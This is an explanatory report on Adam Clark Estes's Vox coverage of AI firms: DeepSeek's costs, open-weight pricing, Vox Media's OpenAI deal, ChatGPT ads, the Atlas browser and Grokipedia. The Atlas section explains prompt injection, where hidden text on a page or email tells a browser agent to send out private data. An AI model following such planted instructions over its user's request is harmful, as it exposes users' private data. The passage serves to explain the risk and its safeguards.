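# Adam Clark Estes's reporting on AI companies and the industry race

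## Who is Adam Clark Estes, and how does he cover AI companies?

Adam Clark Estes is a senior technology correspondent at Vox, an American news website, and the author of its User Friendly newsletter. He previously worked at The Atlantic, Gizmodo and Vice. He covers consumer technology, from phones and laptops to home internet and clean energy, and in recent years has also covered the companies that build artificial intelligence. He approaches those companies mainly as a customer, starting with what a chatbot costs and whether it works, then turning to the business behind it.

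Estes had this habit before he covered AI. His columns on Kotaku Australia's *Adam Clark Estes* page include one on Apple's troubled MacBook keyboards and another on why he regretted upgrading to an iPhone XS, which had picked up a web of scratches in a little over three months. At Vox he also began covering the infrastructure that gadgets depend on. Benton Institute's *Adam Clark Estes* page lists two pieces from the start of the pandemic, one on whether the internet would hold up and one on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite broadband service. A later piece covers how Musk's ties to the federal government could affect Americans' internet connections.

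### What a Vox explainer does

Vox became known for the explainer, an article that gives the background and meaning of a news event for readers who have not followed it. Ezra Klein founded the site, which launched in April 2014. According to Small Wars Journal's *Vox* entry, Vox's signature feature was the "card stack", a reusable set of short entries with the context and key definitions for a topic. Nieman Reports, in a note on co-founder Melissa Bell, also describes Vox as a site focused on explainer journalism.

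Estes's Vox article *DeepSeek is bad for Silicon Valley* (2025) is an explainer, written after the event and mostly from public material, rather than a breaking-news report or an investigation. It covers a Chinese AI company whose new model had set off a fall in technology stocks that Monday. Readers of the business pages already knew the news, and Estes put it in order for them. He drew on DeepSeek's own technical report, an outside comparison of models, an interview the company's founder had given to a Chinese outlet the previous July, and comments from specialists at the AI platform Hugging Face, the Cato Institute and Yale, but he quoted nobody at OpenAI.

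That limits what this kind of article can establish. When a company has published a figure, Estes reports it and attributes it to the company, but he has no way to check it against the company's internal records.

Vox's editors want explainers to do more than give background. Bryan Walsh (2024), who edits the site's Future Perfect section, told readers he was proud of how Vox's AI coverage explained the technology's potential impact while "connecting these developments to our readers' lives". *Explaining It All To You* (2016), a satirical attack on Vox in Current Affairs, mocked the idea that readers need someone to arrange the truth for them in "orderly stacks of notecards with little suggested opinions on them".

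The jibe is partly fair, because whoever writes an explainer chooses which facts count as background, and a reader new to the subject may not notice the view behind that choice. Estes is less open to this criticism than a writer who presents opinions in a neutral voice, because he states his in the first person. In the DeepSeek piece, he hopes for AI that is both powerful and cheap, but concedes that this "could be wishful thinking and a little bit naive".

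The same piece shows how he typically builds an article. He opens by describing himself as a casual and curious user of chatbots who keeps hitting paywalls on the most advanced tools. He introduces DeepSeek as the free alternative, then explains who started the company, how it differs from its American competitors and why Washington is uneasy about it. He also tries the model and finds that it acts much like other chatbots, except that it shows its reasoning. Near the end he returns to the paywall and wonders what a company that gives its product away has planned.

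He also grants that chip counts and computing budgets are "super important metrics" inside the industry, but thinks they mean little to the average user. That is a sensible priority for his readers, but it can miss much of what decides whether an AI company survives, which happens in contracts with businesses and suppliers of computing power that customers don't see. One person's trial of a chatbot is also weak evidence of how millions of others use it.

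### The companies and how they earn money

OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit that meant to build AI for the whole world regardless of financial return, but it has since abandoned that approach. Microsoft is a major backer of OpenAI and also sells its own AI products. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI built Grok. In the period Estes covers, Meta, the owner of Facebook, set itself apart by releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models from China, where Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent build AI too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat their leading models as trade secrets.

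The industry race is the competition among these companies to release better or cheaper products first, and it moves quickly. In June 2026, Apple announced that a conversational version of its assistant Siri, promised two years earlier, would arrive that fall with Google's help. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already moving beyond chatbots to agents, which are programs that write code, use apps and handle workplace tasks.

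A chatbot company pays for computing power every time someone asks a question, even if that person uses the chatbot for free. Companies can make money from users in several ways, most visibly through subscription tiers that offer stronger models or more features at a higher price. When Estes wrote about DeepSeek in January 2025, anyone could use the basic versions of ChatGPT and Claude for free, while unlimited use of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, cost $200 a month. Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a computer for the customer, also required that subscription.

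Software developers instead pay for access to an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own apps send requests to the model. Companies also sign contracts to give chatbots to their staff.

Advertising is a more divisive source of income. After OpenAI decided to bring ads to ChatGPT, Anthropic bought Super Bowl airtime for a commercial with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The Verge (2026) interpreted the commercial as a clear attack on OpenAI. A chatbot company can also earn a commission when a user buys something through its product, much as Vox does from shopping links in some of its articles.

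It is far from clear that all this covers the companies' costs. A commentary in UnHerd (2026) argued that the AI labs need much wider adoption to support their computing costs, and that the product's place in ordinary people's lives was still unclear. An opinion column from April, QOSHE's *Is ChatGPT losing its shine?* (2026), was harsher, saying that OpenAI spent more on marketing and employee share options alone in 2025 than it made in sales. The comparison is a little unfair as a measure of cash, since granting share options is an accounting expense that uses no cash. But it does show how far OpenAI was from covering its own costs, and why a reporter who cares about prices would keep asking who will end up paying.

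### His pieces on AI companies

Estes has written at least six articles on AI companies and their products. The earliest, an explainer on DeepSeek, was on Vox by January 31, 2025. The other five date from the last months of that year. Vox's *Technology* page lists them newest first, so their order is known even where the exact day is uncertain.

Around the start of October, Estes published "We shouldn't let kids be friends with ChatGPT", about OpenAI's protections for young people. Later that month he published "Don't get too excited about AI's downfall", about the industry's place in an anxious economy. He followed it with "ChatGPT's new mission is to fix the broken web", about Atlas, a web browser with a built-in chatbot that OpenAI unveiled on October 21 in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Next was "Elon Musk made his own Wikipedia. What could go wrong?", about the AI-written encyclopedia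 Grokipedia. The last, from late November or early December, was "Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs", an interview about what history can teach on the subject.

Five of his nine articles on that page are about AI. In the other four, he wrote about giving up podcasts for a month, warned about buy-now-pay-later loans, looked at a club for people who want to quit their smartphones, and asked why Instagram wants to be more like television. The page covers only one season of his work, and Vox's editors choose what it displays. AI's share is surely much lower across his whole career, which includes years of writing about gadgets and broadband. A version of Vox's *Technology* page from around the turn of 2026 has nothing newer by him.

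Six articles are enough to see how Estes reasons about these companies, but they are a thin basis for judging his coverage as a whole. They all predate Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign and Apple's new Siri. They also lean toward OpenAI, which is the subject of the pieces on children and on Atlas, and whose prices the DeepSeek explainer uses for comparison.

### Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI is also a business partner of Estes's employer. On May 29, 2024, Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced what it called a strategic partnership with OpenAI. Vox Media's announcement and OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) set out the same terms. OpenAI can draw on Vox Media's journalism for ChatGPT's answers and use the publisher's archives to "enhance its technology". In return, ChatGPT credits Vox Media by name and refers readers to it.

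The partnership also lets Vox Media build with OpenAI's tools for its shopping and advertising businesses. It uses them for Gift Scout, which matches shoppers with presents endorsed by its recommendation site, The Strategist. It also uses them for Forte, its data platform that helps advertisers reach particular groups of readers.

The wording about archives is indirect. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported more directly that OpenAI had licensed the archives to train its models, under a multi-year agreement, and would cite and link to current articles when it used them. The Atlantic, where Estes once worked, signed a similar deal at the same time. Neither publisher disclosed a price, though Axios thought it safe to assume that both were being paid, as in OpenAI's earlier agreements. The closest available figure is for News Corp, the owner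 of The Wall Street Journal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI partners with The Atlantic and The Verge publisher Vox Media* (2024) put its deal, made a week earlier, at a reported $250 million over five years. News Corp and Vox Media differ too much in size and holdings for that figure to indicate Vox Media's price.

The worry about a conflict of interest is that a publisher that gets traffic, technology and probably money from OpenAI has a reason to keep OpenAI happy. Even if no editor gives an order, a reporter might soften a paragraph or avoid an awkward subject without quite deciding to.

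Other critics at the time thought publishers had been too quick to let OpenAI have their valuable content. VentureBeat noted that these included journalists such as Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology publication The Information. A publisher that refused a deal could still have a financial stake in how the AI business turns out. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming billions in damages.

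In reply to the commercial complaint, Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, said the agreement fitted the company's goal to "protect and grow the value of our work and intellectual property". The company's president, Pam Wasserstein, presented the agreement as recognition that good journalism is part of using AI responsibly. The announcement doesn't promise editorial independence, but Vox's ethics policy says its newsrooms have "complete editorial independence" and that the company's revenue businesses never interfere with what journalists produce. The policy also requires staff to step aside from a story or disclose a conflict "when editorially appropriate".

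The policy's examples of conflicts are personal, such as a family relationship, an investment or political activity. It discusses revenue from advertising, sponsorship, branded content and podcasts, but not from licensing articles to an AI company. The policy's general promise is broad enough to include such a deal. However, the promise comes from the party with the conflict, and readers can check it only by looking at the work.

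Estes discloses the agreement. In the DeepSeek piece, directly after first comparing what DeepSeek and its American rivals spent, he states in parentheses that Vox Media is one of several publishers with OpenAI partnerships and that "Our reporting remains editorially independent." The note is early and plain, but it omits the archives, the advertising tools and payment. By comparison, in Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin*, the columnist names a partner's job at Anthropic and links to a full ethics statement.

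Nothing in the published headlines suggests that Estes or his editors go easy on OpenAI. The article on children ran with the subheading "OpenAI still isn't doing enough to protect young people", the subheading on the Atlas piece says the browser "doesn't work right", and the DeepSeek explainer is positive about a competitor. This is decent evidence against crude interference, but much weaker evidence against subtler interference, because readers can't see which stories were never written.

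Chatbots that answer questions directly can also hurt publishers by keeping readers from visiting the sites where the answers came from. Publishers were already under strain, and Platformer counted Vox Media among those that had laid off journalists in 2025. Estes therefore works for a company that could both gain and lose from OpenAI's success, and it is hard to say which would affect a reporter's judgment more.

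## What did he say cheap AI would do to OpenAI and its rivals?

Estes's Vox explainer on DeepSeek is headlined "DeepSeek is bad for Silicon Valley. But it might be great for you." By late 2026 there was enough evidence to judge both claims.

Vox published Estes's article between January 29 and 31, 2025. The article gives DeepSeek's rank in the app stores on Wednesday morning, January 29, and it was online by January 31. The market fall that Estes places on Monday happened on January 27, when the chip designer Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in value, as Garrison Lovely recounts.

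### From the paywall to the stock market

Estes starts his argument with the paywall he kept hitting, and the only price he gives is $200, for the plan with unlimited o1. He doesn't mention ChatGPT Plus, which included limited o1 use for $20, so he makes access seem more expensive than it was for most people.

Then DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a free app, downloadable weights and low prices for developers. The company claimed that R1 matched o1. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thought the claim was roughly fair. DeepSeek had published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six. Erdil still suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since labs tend to publish the scores that make their own models look good.

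Estes saw cheap AI as a threat to Silicon Valley, where investors had put billions of dollars into companies like OpenAI, believing that only huge spending could produce the best models. Less than a week before the crash, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. If a small Chinese company could get similar results for under $6 million, all that spending would offer much less protection from competitors. Estes concluded that even the most advanced AI didn't need to cost billions or come from trillion-dollar companies.

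Users stood to gain from cheap models, which would let more companies build AI into their products and let scientists do more with it. Estes noticed that people were already sharing code that used DeepSeek to do the work of OpenAI's Operator agent for free.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. It used its own cluster, so the figure estimates what renting the chips would have cost.

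DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries. Estes was at first careful to describe the sum as what DeepSeek claimed to have spent on using the equipment. But he compared it with the billions that five American companies had together spent on training, without mentioning DeepSeek's caveat.

Erdil checked the figure against the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it. Turning V3 into R1 cost little more. Erdil guessed about $1 million, and DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

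Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, were much less impressed by the number. They compared it to taking one item from a product's parts list and calling it the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. These estimates don't contradict Erdil's, which covered a training run rather than the whole company.

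The difference matters a lot to a business that depends on subscriptions. At $20 a month, one monthly payment from about 280,000 subscribers would cover V3's training run. Covering $500 million of hardware the same way would take 25 million subscribers, and that excludes salaries and the cost of answering users' questions. Estes's conclusion that advanced AI doesn't need billions therefore rests on the wrong number. DeepSeek was certainly more frugal than OpenAI, but its total costs were well above $6 million.

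### Why open weights push prices down

Estes had a stronger argument about prices. The maker of a closed model decides who may sell it and can charge well above the cost of running it. Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can run it and sell access. A host that charges far more than its computing costs will lose customers to a cheaper one. The makers of closed models then have to offer something clearly better or cut their prices.

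Erdil reported that in January 2025 DeepSeek charged developers $2.20 per million tokens of R1 output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 English words. For $20, the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus, a developer could buy about nine million tokens from R1 or a third of a million from o1.

Erdil attributed most of this to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's very thin one. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 and charged even less for it, which Estes's article didn't mention. So cheap reasoning did not begin with DeepSeek or require open weights, though DeepSeek made investors and the public notice it.

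### Whose servers?

Estes saw drawbacks to DeepSeek's free app, which stored American users' data on Chinese servers and used ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a cloud provider. He explained the fear that the Chinese government could access that data, and thought DeepSeek might end up like TikTok, which Congress had voted to ban unless ByteDance sold it. But he also quoted Sean O'Brien of the Yale Privacy Lab, who had examined the app's network traffic and said that most mainstream apps spy on their users too. Estes also noted that the chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

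O'Brien's comparison is fair about data collection, but it doesn't fully account for which government can demand the data. Estes could have given a better answer from his article, where he explains that anyone can run DeepSeek's models on local servers. Someone who does that sends nothing to China. Few people own hardware that can run the full R1, but an American company could host it for them. The censorship is harder to avoid, since some of it may be in the model's weights.

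He didn't consider what strangers might do with a powerful model after downloading it, a worry that has grown since. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### How far open models trail in late 2026

Estes wrote that DeepSeek had apparently overturned the conventional wisdom that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. The lag has stayed well under a year on most measures, but it was already short before DeepSeek's R1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each major open model's weights became public to the day the first closed model with an equal or better score became publicly available. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind,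 and R1 was 130 days behind.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills that October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private result deserves more weight because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release, so Estes may have been writing when open models were most competitive.

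Open models are still popular. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they probably favor cheap ones more than the market as a whole does.

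Mozilla also found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. The decline began about two years before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek can be responsible for only part of it. The discount for choosing an open model has also shrunk. R1's output cost less than 4% as much as o1's, but in September 2026 the best open model cost about 60% as much as the leading closed one. The two comparisons measure prices slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large change.

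On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which partly answered Estes's question about its plans. Mozilla counts this as the first list price increase for an open model.

### Revenue and spending since the crash

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited new models, a focus on agents and "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic grew even faster, reporting revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter in a securities filing that November, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

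Neither company made an operating profit in that quarter. OpenAI's operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp (2026), so its loss exceeded its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

Spending on AI kept growing, even though DeepSeek had seemed to make it pointless. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, it had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

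Patel and colleagues had predicted this in the week of the crash. They argued that when AI labs learn to train a model more cheaply, they use the savings to train a stronger one. They also saw early signs of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper increases total consumption of it. Demand for Nvidia's chips was already pushing up their rental prices while investors were selling the company's shares.

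### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, almost a year after Estes's explainer, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. The announcement is relevant to his argument and to the old adage he applied to DeepSeek, that if something online is free, you're the product.

Fortune (2026) reported that the ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers for Americans using the free version or Go, an $8 monthly plan. Only adults see them, and the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Education plans have none, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. OpenAI had extended the ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI promised to always offer an ad-free plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that the company had not ruled out putting ads on other paid plans.

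OpenAI's main promise is that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. According to The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*, OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18. Users can dismiss an ad and ask why they are seeing it. But Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* explains that OpenAI does personalize the ads, based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before.

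Critics object to what ads will do to the company's priorities, though they mostly accept that the first ads are easy to recognize. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, David Fewer argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer with far more money to offer, so the developer stops improving the tool for its users and starts shaping them to suit advertisers. Google's founders made a similar point in 1998, two years before Google began selling search ads. They wrote, as Project Liberty recalls in *Ads have entered the AI chat* (2026), that search engines funded by advertising would be biased toward advertisers.

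OpenAI could keep its promise about every answer and still prove these critics right, for instance by designing ChatGPT to hold people's attention longer. *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI?* (2026), an episode of The New York Times' podcast Hard Fork, discussed whether ChatGPT would be steering people toward ad-friendly topics in two or three years.

That is a prediction, and OpenAI's revenue so far doesn't support Fewer's version of it. OpenAI announced that its ad business was bringing in $1 billion a year at its current rate, a claim John Battelle mocked in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. GameBusiness.jp put the company's total revenue at about $50 billion a year, with sales to businesses the biggest driver of growth. Ads therefore supply perhaps 2% of revenue, which is probably too little for OpenAI to put advertisers ahead of paying customers, though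 the temptation will grow if that share does.

### Which half of the headline held up?

The second half of the prediction, which Estes hedged with "might", did come true. Developers got far cheaper models, and they can switch supplier if one raises its prices. Free users gained as well. Around the time of the crash, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get a more advanced model, which the blog post *It’s possible that OpenAI may some day been seen as the WeWork of AI* described as a likely response to DeepSeek. The paywall remained, though, and when OpenAI launched its Atlas browser nine months later, only subscribers got the agent mode. Many free users now see ads.

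The headline "Bad for Silicon Valley" proved mostly wrong, because customers bought far more AI as it got cheaper, and much of the new money went to OpenAI and Anthropic. It was right about share prices that week, and competition from cheap models probably does reduce profits, as OpenAI's price cuts suggest. But OpenAI's losses also reflect its own decision to spend heavily on computing, and the public figures don't separate the two causes.

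## What did he make of the products the companies released?

Estes's DeepSeek explainer was mostly about what AI costs. In October 2025 he wrote about two new products, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Elon Musk's Grokipedia, and thought neither worked properly yet. He was hopeful about Atlas but scathing about Grokipedia.

The Ukrainian news site 112.ua published a rough translation of the Atlas column as *New AI Browsers*, crediting Vox but naming no writer. The column is almost certainly Estes's, because its argument and figures match those in AllMind AI's *ChatGPT’s new mission is to fix the broken web*, a summary that carries the headline of his piece. The translation's exact wording is less reliable, since it swaps the names of the browser Comet and its maker, the AI search company Perplexity.

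### What an AI browser does

The chatbot in an AI browser usually sits in a sidebar next to the page. Before Atlas, people who wanted ChatGPT's help with a web page usually had to copy the text or take a screenshot. In Atlas, ChatGPT could read the open page, so they could ask for a summary or an explanation without leaving it. A new tab opened with a ChatGPT prompt where many people were used to finding Google's search bar.

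An optional feature called browser memories kept details from the sites a person visited. OpenAI gave the example of asking ChatGPT to find all the job postings someone had looked at the previous week and summarize industry trends before an interview. Users could delete the memories or stop ChatGPT from seeing a particular site. OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people browsed unless they agreed.

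In agent mode, ChatGPT could also open tabs and click buttons. Someone planning a dinner party could give it a recipe, and it would find a grocery store, fill a cart and order the ingredients. It worked in the user's browser, so it could act on sites where they had already signed in.

That access made the agent useful but risky. A web page or email can contain hidden text meant for the AI, such as an instruction to send out private data. The agent reads that text along with the user's request, and it may follow the hidden instruction instead of the request. OpenAI barred the agent from downloading files or running code in the browser, and made it pause on banking sites so that the user could watch. The company warned that these safeguards wouldn't stop every attack.

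### What he liked about a browser that didn't work right

Estes tried the AI features in four new browsers, Atlas, Comet, Dia and Opera's Neon. He found that none of them did anything faster or better than he could himself. The browsers that offered agent features and extra memory charged about $20 a month for them.

Estes didn't list the tasks he had tried or how long they took, and he had used Atlas for a few days at most. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* warned that launch day is the worst day to review a language model, because it can take weeks to understand how a new one differs from its rivals. But Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) supported Estes after a month of trials, in which the browsers had occasional bugs and failed at some seemingly simple requests.

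He was hopeful about the simpler half of the product, asking questions. He found it easier to ask ChatGPT about cheap hotels near the best beaches in Maui than to search on Google, where ads and spam had long filled the results page. ChatGPT gave him an organized answer and could use information from his earlier conversations. Browsing this way involved fewer pop-ups and less clutter, which reminded him of using Chrome for the first time nearly 20 years earlier.

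This is a better argument for ChatGPT than for Atlas. ChatGPT had been able to search the web for about a year, and people could ask it about Maui in any browser. Estes expected to stay with Apple's Safari and to keep using Google for some things.

In *ChatGPT's Atlas* (2025), the writer Anil Dash took almost the opposite view and called Atlas the first browser that "actively fights against the web". He objected to it giving people AI-generated text in place of the web itself, the same feature that had spared Estes the pop-ups. Dash's concern is more serious in the long run, because a chatbot needs someone to keep writing the pages it summarizes. Estes's publisher has reason to share that concern, but in this column Estes wrote mainly as a reader tired of clutter.

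### What OpenAI stood to gain from Google

Estes put Google's share at about 90% of the search market and 70% of the browser market, and explained how its search engine and browser support each other. Google released a test version of Chrome in 2008, promising a simple, fast browser with a box at the top of the window for searching Google directly. Three years later it let people sign in to Chrome, so their personal data followed them between computers. That data helped Google sell more personalized ads. According to Estes, the growth of the ad business eventually made both the search results and the browser worse.

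A browser's owner decides where searches go by default. If millions of people began their searches in Atlas, OpenAI would get requests that used to go to Google, including those from people about to book a hotel or buy shoes. It would also learn what they did on other sites. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) described the aim as making ChatGPT the starting point for going online.

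Investors took the threat to Google seriously, at least briefly. Shares of its parent company, Alphabet, fell 2.6% on launch day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025). But OpenAI knew that few people change browsers without a good reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), the company offered higher ChatGPT limits for seven days to anyone who made Atlas their default browser. Most of the new browsers also depended on Google's work, since they used Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome.

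OpenAI explained its reasons differently. In *Launching our new browser, ChatGPT Atlas*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that most people used only a small part of what AI could do. She wanted ChatGPT to become a "super-assistant" connected to the services people need, and eventually "the operating system for your life". Her post doesn't mention Google or advertising.

The two accounts are compatible. In Simo's example, she looks at gluten-free recipes, asks ChatGPT for a week's meal plan based on them and has it order the groceries. Later, ChatGPT remembers her diet when recommending a restaurant. That memory would be convenient for Simo, and knowing her diet would be worth money to a company selling gluten-free bread. Estes ended his column by suggesting that companies like OpenAI might discover how much they could earn by collecting data about their users and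 selling ads. He thought this was probably happening already. OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT less than three months later.

### Atlas closes after less than ten months

OpenAI discontinued Atlas the following summer. Its announcement, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026. Users had to export their bookmarks themselves, and their open tabs and browsing history might not transfer. OpenAI moved the agent features into its ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser with multiple tabs and account logins. It also offered a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

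The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) tied the decision to a wider effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. It described the move as more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing. Bonifacic (2026) likewise argued in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* that OpenAI had only changed its strategy.

That seems right about the technology, which OpenAI kept and said it was improving, but it is too generous about the contest with Google. Someone who uses ChatGPT through a Chrome extension is still using Google's browser, and Google still controls the default search box. OpenAI may still succeed against Google if enough people spend their day in the ChatGPT app, but its attempt to replace Chrome with its own browser failed.

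In October 2025, Estes liked OpenAI's clean new browser but found its agents disappointing. His verdict on the product was sound, but OpenAI has since closed the browser while continuing to work on the agents, so the future he saw in it hasn't arrived in the form he described.

### Grokipedia and its debt to Wikipedia

Musk launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, less than a week after Atlas came out. Estes's Vox article followed on October 30. A copy of it is headlined *Elon Musk created a Wikipedia competitor. What could go wrong?*, which differs slightly from the headline on Vox's technology page.

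Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia, and donations pay for most of it. Quartz explained that xAI's chatbot Grok both writes and checks the articles on Grokipedia. Readers cannot edit entries, but they can report errors through a form. This approach can produce an encyclopedia very quickly, but it relies on Grok to catch its own mistakes.

The site briefly crashed after its launch. It had more than 800,000 entries, compared with nearly 8 million on Wikipedia, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (2025). Estes estimated that Wikipedia was roughly seven times as large, which is a little low based on those figures.

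Musk's case for Grokipedia was that Wikipedia is biased. He had called Wikipedia woke and "an extension of mainstream media propaganda", and he promised that Grokipedia would purge the propaganda and exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Even three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase, would mean about 8 billion articles.

The claim is exaggerated, but the idea behind it is reasonable. Wikipedia's volunteers have opinions, and a careful outsider might notice a slant they no longer see. In The Week's *Grokipedia*, the Swedish historian David Larsson Heidenblad described a growing belief that information compiled by an algorithm is more trustworthy than insight passed between people. To readers who share that belief, an encyclopedia without human editors sounds like a solution.

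Estes wrote that Grokipedia appeared to use Wikipedia as its main source, then added far-right politics and conspiracy theories to certain topics and presented the result as fact. Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, also pointed out that xAI was using material from the site Musk wanted to replace. If Wikipedia is propaganda, as Musk argues, then the articles Grokipedia borrows from it contain the same propaganda. Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, readers have to trust that Grok's changes removed bias rather than adding it.

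### How much of it was false?

Estes called Grokipedia "a sort of self-sustaining nuclear reaction of misinformation" and attributed this judgment to early analysis of the site. He was writing three days after the site launched, so there had been little time to study it.

Journalists soon found examples that supported him. In *Elon Musk's latest move*, Dezső found that Grokipedia could cite Infowars, a website notorious for conspiracy theories, and that Grokipedia promoted the "empirical basis" of the "white genocide" conspiracy theory. Tuquero (2025) reviewed Grokipedia for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* and concluded that it was a spin-off of Wikipedia made with less care over sourcing and accuracy.

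Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia collects more of these reports. Wired found a false claim that pornography had worsened the AIDS epidemic, and Futurism found that the entry on Tesla's Cybertruck promoted the vehicle and criticized media coverage of it. The examples come from outside publications, which matters because Wikipedia is hardly a neutral source on a rival. Several of them concern Musk or his companies, which is especially worrying because he controls the encyclopedia.

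These examples are good evidence that Grokipedia published serious falsehoods and slanted articles, but not of how common the problem was, because reporters looked up the subjects most likely to go wrong. If one entry in a hundred contained a serious falsehood, there would have been about 8,000 such entries, enough to provide the examples for every critical article written that fall. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose entries at random, check each claim and do the same for Wikipedia. Estes's narrower statement, that the trouble affected certain topics, is much better supported than his nuclear reaction.

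Estes also complained that Grokipedia had no photos or links, which made it look like the answer to a chatbot prompt. He presumably meant links between articles, since other reviewers could examine its sources. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, thought it was worse than Wikipedia because it was a walled garden without many of Wikipedia's interactive functions. Gildersleve also warned that AI tools were taking content and readers from Wikipedia, a danger that would remain even if Grokipedia disappeared.

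### Could bad entries spread to other chatbots?

Estes worried that Grokipedia would make the rest of the web worse. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so if Grok puts a false claim into an encyclopedia entry, xAI or a competitor may later train a new model on it. That model could then repeat the claim to someone who has never heard of Grokipedia. If it is the next version of Grok, it might also write the claim into more entries, and the cycle would sustain itself.

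Grokipedia's effect on AI models depends on the companies that build them. A developer can leave the site out of its training data, and if it doesn't, the data may also include accurate accounts that contradict Grokipedia's false claims. The risk is greatest for obscure subjects, where Grokipedia might supply a large share of the available text. It is also greater for xAI's own models, since the company has less reason to exclude its own encyclopedia. Estes said only that Grokipedia "might" train other models, and he raised this as a fear about what would happen if the site became popular.

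### Releasing products before they are ready

Both companies admitted that their products were unfinished. OpenAI called agent mode a preview and said it might make mistakes on complicated tasks. Musk labeled Grokipedia version 0.1 and promised that version 1.0 would be ten times better.

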